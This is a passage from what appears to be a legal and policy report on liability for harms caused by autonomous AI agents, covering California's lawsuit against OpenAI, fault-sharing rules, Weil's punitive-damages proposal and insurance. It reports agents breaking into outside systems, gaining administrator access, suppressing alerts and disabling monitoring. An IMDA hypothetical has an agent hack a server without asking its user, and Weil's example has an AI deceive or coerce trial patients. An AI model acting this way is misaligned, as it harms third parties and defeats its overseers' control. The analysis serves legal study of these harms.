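Bonta also alleges that OpenAI deceived its customers and the public. The company had described robust monitoring and secure test environments (sandboxes), but he says it broke its own policies and continued testing after signs that the safeguards were inadequate. Bonta also cites OpenAI's report in October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

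The state must show that the statements were likely to mislead people, but not that anyone relied on them or lost money. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court allowed a similar claim over Nike's public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories. Nike argued that it was taking part in a public debate. The court held that a company's factual statements about its own operations, made to promote its sales, could count as commercial speech, which has less protection under the US Constitution.

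The deception claim seems stronger than the nuisance claim, because the state can compare OpenAI's public statements with the company's internal records. The main difficulty will be finding statements specific enough to be false. A promise to take safety seriously is too vague, but a statement that the test computers had no internet access is easy to check. The date of each statement also matters, because an assurance that was reasonable in April could be misleading in July, after staff had seen agents reach the internet and take over an internal service.

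### The eighty incidents

Bonta says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state's examples include RubyGems, the German website DseWiki and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. Agents also gained administrator access to the system that stores OpenAI's passwords and keys. OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems, and some agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

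The figure of 80 events is important because it comes from the company, but it is hard to interpret. "Loss of control" can mean anything from one forbidden step to an attack by hundreds of agents, and 80 events in a few thousand tests would be much more worrying than 80 in many millions. Lotz mentions reports of tens of thousands of possible cases of agents misbehaving, so the total depends heavily on what people count.

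Bonta demanded more information in September through legally binding subpoenas. He says OpenAI sent mostly public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. A judge can settle the dispute by ordering disclosure. The resulting records could matter more than the total, because they would show what OpenAI's staff knew before each incident.

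### Penalties and surrendered profits

California is seeking an injunction, abatement, civil penalties and disgorgement. Disgorgement means giving up profits made through wrongdoing, so unlike damages, it doesn't depend on the victim's loss. A law in force since 2024 allows the attorney general to seek disgorgement in unfair competition cases, and the money goes to a state fund for victims of consumer fraud.

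The state would have to link a profit to the unlawful practice. OpenAI did not sell the research model behind most of the intrusion, so the state could not claim profits from its sale. It might instead claim what OpenAI saved by not taking precautions. For example, if the company had avoided 10 million dollars in monitoring costs, the state could claim that sum as a gain. To claim profits from ChatGPT, the state would need evidence that misleading assurances about testing had helped to sell it, and most customers probably never read those assurances.

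Penalties do not depend on profit. The maximum under the Unfair Competition Law is $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. Eighty incidents would bring at most $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI, while 100,000 misleading communications would bring up to $250 million. A California appeals court counted communications in 2022, when it upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants. The state and the county where the case is heard share such penalties, and victims receive none of the money.

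### OpenAI's reply to California

Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit seemed to target OpenAI alone for a problem that "every major AI lab" had found. He called the company's response to the intrusion extensive and transparent, saying OpenAI had published its own technical report and an independent one, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from instructions or goals. He also said the company would keep working with Bonta's office on industry-wide safety standards.

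This argument is partly fair. Anthropic's models also broke into real organisations, and a rule for all developers would do more good than an order against one. If OpenAI's precautions were normal for the industry, that would be some evidence that they were reasonable. But a defendant cannot usually escape liability by showing that others did the same, and it is hard to call a danger unforeseeable when every major laboratory has identified it.

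OpenAI's transparency makes an injunction look less necessary and weakens the accusation of secrecy, at least for the period after July. But LASST took much of its account from the reports that OpenAI and METR published. If courts punish companies mainly for what they disclose, other companies may publish less. A judge could reduce that problem by giving credit for prompt disclosure when setting penalties, while still holding OpenAI responsible for what happened before the disclosure.

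### Florida, the federal inquiry and the five-company suit

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive on 1 June 2026, before the intrusion. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT harmed users, including by encouraging suicide and helping mass shooters. On 28 September the state asked the court for a temporary injunction against developing models without independent oversight. The request was still pending at the end of that month. Its weak point is that evidence about conversations in Florida does not directly show a need to stop the development of new models in California while the case continues.

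The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has confirmed that it is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. News organisations reported this on 30 September. The investigation covers more than the intrusion, and confirming it does not amount to accusing the companies of wrongdoing. To prove an unfair practice, the FTC would have to show substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid, which would be difficult if most of the harm fell on companies' computer systems. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *AMG Capital v. FTC* (2021), the agency has had less power to make companies give up profits.

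On 12 November, four nonprofits whose lawyers include Whitmer sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites incidents such as the Hugging Face attack and the companies' own warnings that AI could cause catastrophe. The plaintiffs argue that the companies know they have no reliable way to control their systems. They ask the court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

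Those warnings are good evidence that the companies knew about the general risk, but the plaintiffs still have to connect their own losses to an unlawful or unfair practice by each company. The order they want is an even greater obstacle. It would freeze the work of five of the largest AI developers, which would come close to making complex economic policy, and California judges can decline an unfair competition claim that would require them to do that. The court could grant a narrower order on testing, but the plaintiffs would then need evidence about each company's tests. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so the deadline had not arrived in either this suit or the state's by early December.

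### What it means that Hugging Face had not sued

Whitmer called Hugging Face "the obvious potential plaintiff" and said LASST went ahead because the company was not acting, which he attributed to "structural reasons". One possible reason is that Hugging Face depends on good relations with companies that publish models on its platform, including OpenAI. A lawsuit would also draw scrutiny to its security, including the working credentials that agents found on the internet. The two companies may have agreed on compensation privately, though neither has announced this.

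As the owner of the computers, Hugging Face could claim damages under section 502, including the cost of checking whether the intruders had altered anything. This claim would avoid the usual negligence rule against compensating purely financial loss. Hugging Face would still have to prove knowledge, but not the indirect injury that LASST relies on. It generally has three years to bring the claim, so its silence in 2026 does not mean it has given up its rights.

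Unless Hugging Face sues, the courts may never decide how much the intrusion cost or whether OpenAI must pay for it. LASST's case seeks an injunction, but it could also affect a later claim by Hugging Face. Hugging Face might be able to rely on a finding that OpenAI knowingly caused the access. If LASST lost, Hugging Face could normally still try to prove this itself, because it was not a party to LASST's case.

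### The worked case

If the ticket seller in the worked case were in California, it could claim its 50,000 euros under section 502 as the computer's owner. In the single case the claim would probably fail, because nobody at the operator or developer knew about the break-in in time.

After the faulty update, sellers whose systems the agents entered later could get a different result. Suppose the operator learned of the first 50 break-ins, understood that the agents were still attacking ticket sellers and left the agents running. The other 350 sellers, whose losses come to 17.5 million euros, would have a much stronger case that the operator knowingly caused the access. The first 50 would still struggle to prove that the operator acted knowingly.

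A public lawsuit like Bonta's would not fill that gap. If a court counted each of the 400 break-ins as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $1 million, and none of it would go to the ticket sellers.

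## Dividing the loss among developer, operator and user

In the worked case, a court might find the developer, the operator, the user and the cold store's owner all partly at fault. It would then have to decide how much each must pay and who bears the shortfall if one of them cannot.

### The rules for sharing a loss

Courts in most places reduce a victim's damages by the victim's own share of the fault, a rule called comparative fault. In many American states, the victim gets nothing once her share reaches a cut-off, usually 50% or 51%. With a 50% cut-off, a victim who lost 100,000 euros receives 51,000 if the jury puts her share at 49%, and nothing if it puts it at 50%. A few states keep the older rule of contributory negligence, under which any fault by the victim defeats the claim.

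A second set of rules determines how much the victim can collect from each defendant. Under proportionate liability (also called several liability), each defendant pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full amount the defendants owe from any one of them. Suppose a victim who lost 100,000 euros is 10% at fault, an operator 30% and a user 60%, and the user has no money. The victim could collect 30,000 euros from the operator under proportionate liability, or 90,000 euros under joint and several liability.

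| Rules | The victim receives (euros) |
|---|---|
| Comparative fault, proportionate liability | 30,000 |
| Comparative fault, joint and several liability | 90,000 |
| Comparative fault, joint and several liability only for a defendant with most of the fault | 30,000 |
| Contributory negligence | 0 |

English courts normally apply joint and several liability when several people cause the same damage. The rules vary among American states. California, for example, makes careless defendants jointly liable for a victim's financial losses but liable for pain and suffering only in proportion to their fault.

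A defendant that has paid more than its share can claim the excess from the others, which lawyers call contribution. Under the UK's *Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978*, the court orders whatever is "just and equitable" given each party's responsibility for the damage, from nothing to full reimbursement. The Act applies even if one party is liable for breach of contract and another for negligence. Litigation Letter's *Assessing contribution* reports that in *Brian Warwicker v HOK* (2005), the Court of Appeal said judges should give most weight to responsibility for the damage and only limited weight to anything else. A developer's wealth would therefore probably not increase its share.

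The best-known recent case dividing fault between the maker and the user of an automated system involved Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed. In April 2019 George McGee was using it in Florida when he bent down to look for his phone. The car went through a junction at about 62 miles an hour, killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The victims' losses came to $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $43 million because Florida uses proportionate liability. Straight Arrow News' *Jury finds Tesla partially liable in deadly Autopilot crash* reports that the jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million as punishment. A judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Insurance Journal (2026)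 expected Tesla to appeal.

McGee was supposed to be watching the road. A jury might well assign a smaller share of the loss to someone whose agent was sold as able to work without supervision.

### Moving the loss by contract

Companies often agree in advance who will bear such losses. One company may give another an indemnity, which is a promise to repay what the other has to pay to outsiders. Like a liability cap, an indemnity does not bind anyone outside the contract. The 1978 Act leaves such agreements between defendants in force, so they can override the shares a court would have set.

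Suppose an operator and a developer are equally responsible for the cold-store worker's injury, and the damages are 100,000 euros. The worker receives the full amount in every case below, but how much each company ultimately pays depends on the contract between them and sometimes on whom the worker sues.

| Contract between the companies | Final cost if the worker sues the operator (euros) | Final cost if the worker sues the developer (euros) |
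|---|---|---|
| Nothing agreed | Operator 50,000, developer 50,000 | Operator 50,000, developer 50,000 |
| The developer owes the operator at most 10,000 | Operator 90,000, developer 10,000 | Operator 50,000, developer 50,000 |
| The operator indemnifies the developer | Operator 100,000 | Operator 100,000 |

A cap therefore protects the developer against claims from the operator but not from the worker. Developers have good reason to ask for an indemnity as well, though an indemnity is useless if the operator has no money.

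A cap that the victim has accepted can also hurt a company that never agreed to it. Suppose the cold store's owner had bought another service from the developer, under a contract that capped all the owner's claims against the developer at 20,000 euros. The owner could still collect its full damages from the operator. But the Act does not make the developer contribute more than the owner could have won from the developer, so the operator would get back at most 20,000 euros.

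Some legislators restrict these agreements. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers automated decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, insurance and health care, and most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027. If such a decision breaks anti-discrimination law, courts must divide liability between the developer and the business using the system according to their relative fault. The developer is liable only for uses it intended.

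Law firms differ on which indemnification clauses Colorado's AI law voids. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) says the law voids indemnification clauses, whereas Holland & Knight (2026) says it voids only those that cover a party's own discrimination. If Holland & Knight is right, a developer could still promise to compensate a customer for the developer's own mistakes. Goodwin expects the restriction to push developers and their customers towards testing their systems, because neither can pass on the cost of its own failures.

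Colorado already had a similar rule for builders. *C.R.S. Section 13-21-111.5* voids construction contract clauses that make one firm pay for injury or damage caused by another firm's negligence, partly to improve workplace safety. The same reasoning would apply to agents, since a developer that can shift all its liability to small operators has less reason to test its updates. The drawback is that companies could no longer assign a risk to whichever of them can insure it most cheaply.

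### The Singapore group's example

IMDA's working group tested the rules on an invented case. Company Y sells a general-purpose personal assistant that operates a computer much as a person does. Y states in its terms that the agent may take unexpected actions and that users remain responsible for them. Alice lets the agent read a document, stored with cloud company Z, that contains her phone number and card details. She tells the agent to ask her before doing anything sensitive or high-impact.

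Alice then asks the agent to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance, so the agent cannot read the document. It breaks into Z's servers despite their industry-standard security. The break-in prolongs Z's downtime and accidentally makes other customers' documents public, and some of those customers lose money to identity thieves. The agent's written reasoning shows that it recognised the break-in as a high-impact action and would have asked Alice first, but went ahead because it concluded that she was asleep and the class might fill up.

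On negligence, the group thought each actor could foresee that its carelessness might cause harm. As in English law, the harder issue was whether the companies owed a duty to strangers such as Z and its customers. Some members thought a company's control over its agents could be a reason to impose that duty.

| Actor | Possible failure of care | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Not training the model to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts; not disclosing known weaknesses | It could not know how Y and Alice would use the model |
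| Tool provider | Not blocking websites known to be harmful | Its software correctly carried out the clicks the agent chose |
| Company Y | Not testing how the agent behaves when blocked; no approval step that works | It warned users about unexpected actions |
| Alice | Not watching the agent | She told it to ask, and constant watching would defeat its purpose |
| Z | Not guarding against agents in particular | It met the industry's security standard |

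The group proposed judging Alice as a "reasonable non-technical user". The agent's reasoning also helps her, because it suggests that a more careful instruction would have made no difference. But such reasoning does not always accurately explain why a model acted, so a court should be cautious about relying on it alone.

Members also doubted that anyone could have foreseen a personal assistant responding to a maintenance break by hacking. They concluded that the break-in could have happened even though everyone took reasonable care, in which case Z and its customers would bear their own losses. The group finished its discussions in May 2026, before the Hugging Face intrusion made such break-ins easier to foresee, but its doubt about a duty to strangers remains.

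The group considered a strict liability rule under which Z and its customers could claim from any company in a defined set, such as the developer or Company Y. The companies would then divide the cost according to how much control each had. Because the technical dispute over their shares could last for years, the law might name one company to pay first, chosen for its finances or its closeness to the user. The group did not settle which companies should be in the set or which should pay first.

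Members disagreed about the whole idea. Supporters wanted to spare victims from arguing over technical causes, and thought it would lead companies to limit what their agents can do. Opponents raised the usual objections to strict liability, including that it allows unlimited claims and treats careful and careless companies alike.

Possible compromises included limiting strict liability to high-risk uses or to sales to consumers, capping the amount, or covering only victims within one or two steps of the agent. A one-step limit might cover Z's downtime but not the identity theft. That would keep claims manageable but exclude Z's customers, who were least able to protect themselves because they had no dealings with the agent.

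### What a victim must prove

Any division of fault depends on evidence, and companies in the chain hold most of it.

| What the victim has to show | Records that could show it | Who usually has them |
|---|---|---|
| Whose agent it was | Connection records, account and session numbers | Victim, operator |
| What the agent did | A timed log of tool use, file changes and payments | Operator, tool provider |
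| What the user allowed | The instruction, settings and approvals | Operator, user |
| That a company was careless | Test results, alerts, complaints, dates of updates | Developer, operator |
| That proper care would have prevented the harm | The exact model version and settings, to repeat the task | Developer, operator |
| The size of the loss | Repair bills, accounts, medical records | Victim |

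Some of IMDA's group thought courts could handle these difficulties as they do in other technical cases. Others thought it nearly impossible to show what had gone wrong inside a trained model, because nobody can say exactly how much data, or what variety, it needed to be trained properly. The first view seems right for claims about a missing approval step or an ignored alert, which are fairly easy to prove, and the second for claims about careless training. Victims may therefore find it easier to sue operators, even when the developer contributed more to the harm.

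The Tesla case shows how much can depend on a single record. Moments after the crash, the car sent Tesla a file showing what its cameras had detected, and marked its own copy for deletion. For years, Tesla told the victims' lawyers that it did not have the data. According to Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, the lawyers got the car's computer back from the police in 2024 and hired a hacker, who found the deleted data within minutes. Tesla then found that it had the file on its own servers. The judge found too little evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but made the company pay for recovering it.

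The file showed that the car had detected a pedestrian about 116 feet away. The victims' lawyers argued that the car should have warned the driver, while Tesla argued that he would have had time to react if he had been paying attention. Even when a good log makes clear what happened, a jury may still have to decide who was more to blame.

A victim of an agent may have less evidence than someone harmed by a physical machine, because the agent often runs on a company's servers and leaves no wreckage to examine. The EU's product liability directive lets courts order disclosure of evidence. Interface recommends compulsory logs and identifiers that show whose agent is acting. An identifier would help trace an agent that visits a website openly, but an agent that breaks in with stolen credentials may not carry one.

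### How mock jurors shared the AI's blame

Jurors may blame the AI system itself, which cannot pay. To study where that blame goes, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, recruited 199 Americans online and gave each two of four invented cases. Every case involved a $100,000 loss. In one, a shop owner and a restaurant owner share a server. The shop owner has ignored advice to back up and label his files. The restaurant owner asks an AI system to fix his slow website, and it deletes data without asking, most of it the shop's.

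Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the AI company, the user and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again. Finally, participants learned one set of legal rules and divided the fault a third time, while a calculator showed what each party would pay or receive.

About 36% of participants blamed the AI system in at least one case. Three of them gave identical first answers about a leaked manuscript, assigning 15% of the blame to the AI, but then reassigned that 15% very differently.

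| Answer | Victim | AI company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second answer, participant A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second answer, participant B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second answer, participant C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Participant A gave the AI's whole share to the company. Participant B split it among the other three parties, roughly keeping their proportions. Participant C raised the combined share of the victim and the user by more than the AI's share, which would cut the victim's compensation from $90,000 to $75,000.

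Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage" and measure it in two ways. The first assumes that the company should take all of the AI's blame, and finds that some of it leaked to the victim or user in 71 of 97 answers (73%). The second assumes that the other parties' shares should grow in proportion, and finds leakage in 26 of 95 (27%). The lower figure is better evidence of bias against victims and users, because the higher one depends on the disputed assumption that the company should answer for everything its AI does. The study had no comparison group that reconsidered its answers with the AI system still on the list, so some of the changes may have come from reconsidering alone.

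The third round tested whether jurors adjust their findings to avoid a harsh legal rule, and they rarely did. Among people who learned a rule with a cut-off, 10 of 258 answers crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. Nine of those 10 changes helped the victim. One participant reduced the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to save the claim, and gave the same reasons as before. Another raised the company's share from 10% to 51%, which made it liable for the user's share too, and cited an assurance about data safety that was not in the case.

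Across all four rules, learning about a cut-off made a result on the victim's side of it 3.9 percentage points more likely (uncertainty range 0.3 to 7.6). The effect of each rule alone was too small to distinguish from chance. But many first divisions of fault were far from a cut-off, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. An earlier study by Best and Donohue found that real juries were less likely to put a victim's fault above 50% in states where this would end the claim, although other differences between the states could explain that.

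The participants were also unlike a real jury. All had at least a bachelor's degree, and they read short summaries, heard no lawyers and did not deliberate. The study treated the developer and the operator as one company, so it cannot show how jurors would choose between them.

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for anyone who carelessly supplies or uses generative AI. This would protect a victim when blame shifts to a user who cannot pay, but not when it shifts to the victim, as it did in a good number of the answers. Treating the agent as the operator's employee would address both problems, because American courts add an employee's share of fault to the employer's. In *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), a Pennsylvania jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The combined 64% exceeded the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability,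 so the employer became liable for the whole loss.

### Shifting liability as autonomy rises

A legislature could reduce these arguments by deciding in advance who is responsible for each kind of agent. Interface proposes five levels of autonomy, based on how broad the agent's tasks are, who decides when and how it acts, and how freely it can reach outside systems. Users would generally remain responsible at levels 1 to 3, where they are clearly in charge. At levels 4 and 5, responsibility would move towards the companies that built the agent, and strict liability might be suitable at level 5.

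British law on self-driving cars offers a model for dividing the loss. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of a car that was driving itself pays the victim and can then claim from whoever was responsible. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. The car can hand control back to that person if it gives them enough time to take over. An AI agent's request for approval could return control to the user in the same way, but a request sent when the user is probably asleep should not count.

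Interface hopes the levels would encourage companies to build in approval steps, since an agent with fewer powers would carry less liability. It accepts that users have to judge for themselves which agents are safe, because nobody authorises agents the way the British government must authorise self-driving cars. It also accepts that people might choose the most autonomous agent to escape responsibility, and that researchers have no reliable way to measure autonomy, which depends on the agent's tools and settings as well as its model.

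The last objection is serious because an agent can change level during an evening, for instance if its user turns off approvals. The proposal also treats model developers and operators as a single group with shared responsibility, which would make it easier for a victim to claim but leave the companies to argue about their shares. The proposal is therefore more useful for deciding when the user should stop paying than for dividing the loss between companies.

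### The worked case

Suppose an English court finds both companies careless and awards 400,000 euros in damages for the spoiled stock and the worker's injury. It holds the cold store's owner one-third responsible for both losses. The ticket seller's loss of 50,000 euros is left out because it is purely economic, and the user's 4,000 because her bank will probably refund it.

In the first version, the user was careful and the operator was mainly to blame for giving the agent too much freedom. In the second, the user had switched off a safety limit and ignored a warning about earlier break-ins. The table shows the final cost to each party, rounded to the nearest thousand, if everyone can pay.

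| Party | Careful user: share | Cost (euros) | Careless user: share | Cost (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | One-sixth | 67,000 | One-sixth | 67,000 |
| Operator | One-half | 200,000 | One-sixth | 67,000 |
| User | None | 0 | One-third | 133,000 |
| Cold store's owner | One-third | 133,000 | One-third | 133,000 |

The owner can claim the full 200,000 euros for its stock from the operator, and the worker can likewise claim the full 100,000. If the user was careful, the operator then recovers 67,000 from the developer and 33,000 from the owner, whose unchanged password contributed to the worker's injury. If the operator had agreed to indemnify the developer, its cost would rise to 267,000.

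If the user was careless, the operator would have to recover another 133,000 euros from her. If she has no money and nobody else covers her share, the operator bears 200,000 in total, as much as when it was mainly to blame. Under proportionate liability, the victims would bear her share instead, with the owner losing a further 100,000 and the worker a further 33,000.

An American jury could change the result far more with a small adjustment. If it raised the owner's share from one-third to one-half, the owner would receive 150,000 euros for its stock in a state without a cut-off, but nothing in a state that bars claims at 50%.

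## Losses larger than the defendants can pay

A court can order a company to pay 30 million euros, but the victims cannot collect money the company does not have. Suppose a legislature has made the operator in the worked case liable for every loss after the faulty update. The operator has 3 million euros in assets and 5 million in liability insurance, so the victims can collect 8 million of the 30 million, or about 27%. If every victim recovers the same percentage of their loss, each injured worker receives about 27,000 euros for an injury valued at 100,000.

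The victims may recover even less. A bank that has lent money against the operator's assets usually gets paid first, and the victims generally cannot claim from the operator's shareholders. The insurer may also pay less than the policy limit. If the policy covers only injury and physical damage, the insurer pays 2 million euros for the stock and the injuries, and the other victims share the operator's 3 million, for a total of 5 million, or about 17% of the losses. Under joint and several liability, the victims could collect the rest from a wealthy developer, but only if the developer is also liable.

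In 2013 a runaway oil train killed 47 people in Lac-Mégantic, a town in Quebec. The railway had 25 million Canadian dollars of liability insurance and filed for bankruptcy within weeks. The victims eventually shared a settlement of more than 400 million, most of it paid by other companies connected with the shipment.

### Why insolvency weakens deterrence

Lawyers call a defendant that cannot pay "judgment-proof". Steven Shavell showed in 1986 that such a defendant tends to take too little care, because it ignores the part of the harm it won't have to pay for.

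Suppose again that safeguards costing 200,000 euros a year would cut the yearly risk of the 30-million-euro failure from 2% to 0.5%. They would prevent an average of 450,000 euros of harm a year. But the operator and its insurer have only 8 million euros at stake, so they would save an average of 120,000 a year, which is less than the safeguards cost. The safeguards would pay for themselves only if the two had at least 13.3 million at stake. If the insurer charges the same premium with or without safeguards, the operator considers only its own 3 million, and its average saving falls to 45,000 a year.

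The operator also has little financial reason to limit a loss that will bankrupt it anyway. Sending the update to a few customers first might reduce the damage from 30 million euros to 10 million, but the operator would lose everything in both cases.

Large developers could easily pay 30 million euros, but a bigger disaster could cause losses that even they couldn't pay. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil says that insurance policies tend to reach their limit at around 10 billion dollars. American regulators value a life at roughly 10 million dollars, so such a policy would cover about 1,000 deaths. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) puts the damages that insurers could mostly cover at about 20 billion dollars. Victims couldn't sue if a disaster destroyed the legal system.

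### Weil's proposal

Punitive damages are money a court awards on top of compensation, normally to punish very bad conduct. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes using them to make companies pay in advance for catastrophes too large to compensate. A court would add them after a near miss, meaning a smaller accident that reveals the same danger.

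Weil's post *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* illustrates the proposal with an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. The system cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part. Some fall ill and sue. The harm is limited, but the developer could not have been sure that it would stay limited.

Each claimant's punitive damages would be

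S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- N is the uninsurable harm that the company's conduct should have been expected to cause, meaning its size multiplied by its probability.
- CP is the claimant's ordinary compensation.
- CT is the total compensable harm expected from the same conduct.
- EP measures how far precautions against the claimant's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. It is 1 if halving the expected injury also halves that risk, and 0.2 if it cuts the risk by only 10%.
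- EA is the average of that measure across all the compensable harms.

Suppose a system has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing a loss of 1 trillion euros. N is then 10 million euros a year. The system also has a 1 in 100 chance each year of a near miss that would injure one person and lead to 5 million euros in ordinary damages, so CT is 50,000 euros a year. If this is the only compensable harm, EP and EA are equal, and the award is

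S = 10 million × (5 million / 50,000) × 1 = 1 billion euros

The developer would expect to pay this award about once a century, or an average of 10 million euros a year, which equals the expected annual harm from the catastrophe. A near miss with damages of only 50,000 euros would lead to the same award, because CP and CT would shrink together.

The result depends on what CT means, and Weil's post is inconsistent. He defines it as harm expected in advance but later says that a court need only estimate the harm the system has actually done. Under the second definition, CT is 5 million euros and the award is 10 million. Since the near miss happens about once a century, the developer would expect to pay only 100,000 euros a year for a danger that costs 10 million a year. The proposal therefore achieves its aim only under the first definition, which requires a court to estimate the probabilities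 of both the near miss and the catastrophe.

### How a court would find the probabilities

Weil expects each side to call experts, who could use safety tests to estimate whether the model could take each route to a catastrophe and how likely it was to do so. Adding up the expected harm from these routes would give a minimum value for N, since the tests might miss others. The jury would have to decide what a reasonable company would have estimated when it trained or released the system, without assuming the company knew the accident would happen.

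Small disagreements between experts would hardly matter, but experts could easily disagree by a factor of a thousand. The table shows the award for a possible loss of 1 trillion euros.

| Yearly chance of the catastrophe | Award if a near miss has a 1 in 100 yearly chance (euros) | Award if a near miss has a 1 in 10 yearly chance (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 100 million | 10 million |
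| 1 in 100,000 | 1 billion | 100 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 billion | 10 billion |

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. A claimant might also quote that estimate, but Weil would not use a figure like it, because the jury has to estimate the risk from one company's decision about one system.

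He also argues in the interview that juries can be imprecise as long as they do not consistently err in one direction, because companies respond to the award they expect on average. This argument is weaker when an award can exceed what a company is able to pay. A company that can pay at most 20 billion euros pays only 20 billion when a jury mistakenly awards 100 billion, but it keeps the full benefit of every award that is too low. It would therefore pay too little on average even if juries were unbiased.

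### Other objections to the proposal

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that such awards would be unprecedented and might violate the US Constitution's guarantee of due process. American courts normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, a requirement Weil would drop. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable. The award in the example is 200 times the compensation. The best precedent for Weil's proposal is *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), in which the court allowed an award of 526 times the compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm than it did, but that defendant had acted in bad faith. German courts do not award punitive damages.

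Companies might also prevent the small accidents without reducing the large danger. For example, a developer could train its agents to avoid the kinds of break-in that victims notice. Weil acknowledges this problem in a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* and proposes giving heavy weight to EP, so that a company pays little extra for accidents whose prevention would not reduce the risk of catastrophe. This is logical, but it adds another number that nobody knows how to measure. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* adds that suitable near misses may be hard to find, and a danger that gives no warning would never lead to an award.

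An operator with 8 million euros cannot pay 1 billion. Weil would therefore require developers to carry liability insurance, but several American states, including California, forbid insurance against punitive damages. His approach is most useful against a rich company whose system has already shown a serious fault, and much less useful against a small operator.

### How insurers have responded

Most insurers have not explicitly decided whether to cover AI. Douglas reports in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* that more than 90% of their exposure to AI is in "silent" cover, meaning policies that neither include nor exclude it. For example, a doctor's malpractice policy may cover a mistake made with AI because nobody wrote an exclusion. In a 2026 survey by the insurance broker Gallagher, one in five insurance professionals said their clients had already suffered losses linked to AI.

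Silent cover can lead to long disputes after a large loss. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 disabled computers at the drug company Merck, which claimed about 1.4 billion dollars under its property policies. The insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for acts of war. Merck won in a New Jersey appeal court in 2023 and settled in January 2024, more than six years after the attack. Many of the ticket sellers in the worked case could not wait that long for payment.

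Some insurers now want to exclude AI from their coverage. In January 2026 Verisk, a company whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for other types of business insurance. If the operator's policy contained an exclusion like these, the victims could recover only the operator's 3 million euros of assets, a tenth of their losses.

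Other companies sell specialised cover. Munich Re, a German insurer, has offered insurance for AI performance since 2018. Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling policies through Lloyd's of London in 2025 for claims that arise when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Armilla's cover suits a chatbot whose accuracy has dropped better than an agent capable enough to break into a computer.

If the operator had a 2% chance each year of a claim for its full 5 million euros of cover, that cover would cost at least 100,000 euros a year before the insurer's expenses and profit. But insurers have seen too few claims to tell whether the risk is 2% or 0.2%. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues point out in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (2024) that losses may also occur at the same time, because many agents will use the same few models. An insurer that covered 200 similar operators using the same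 model could owe 1 billion euros after a single bad update.

Anat Lior, a law professor who advises an insurer, told Douglas that she does not expect AI exclusions to spread as exclusions did in the early years of cyber insurance, because AI is used for so many purposes. She thinks insurers will adapt existing policies, probably only after a large loss. The AI exclusions already available are some evidence against her forecast, although insurers do not have to use them.

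### What Anthropic told investors

A company that offers shares to the American public has to describe the risks to its business. Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus used 93 of its 335 pages for this, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). One of the risks listed is that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention".

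Anthropic also told investors that its insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage", Zeballos-Roig reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. Nolan quotes the company's warning that a catastrophe may exceed what any single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", can cover.

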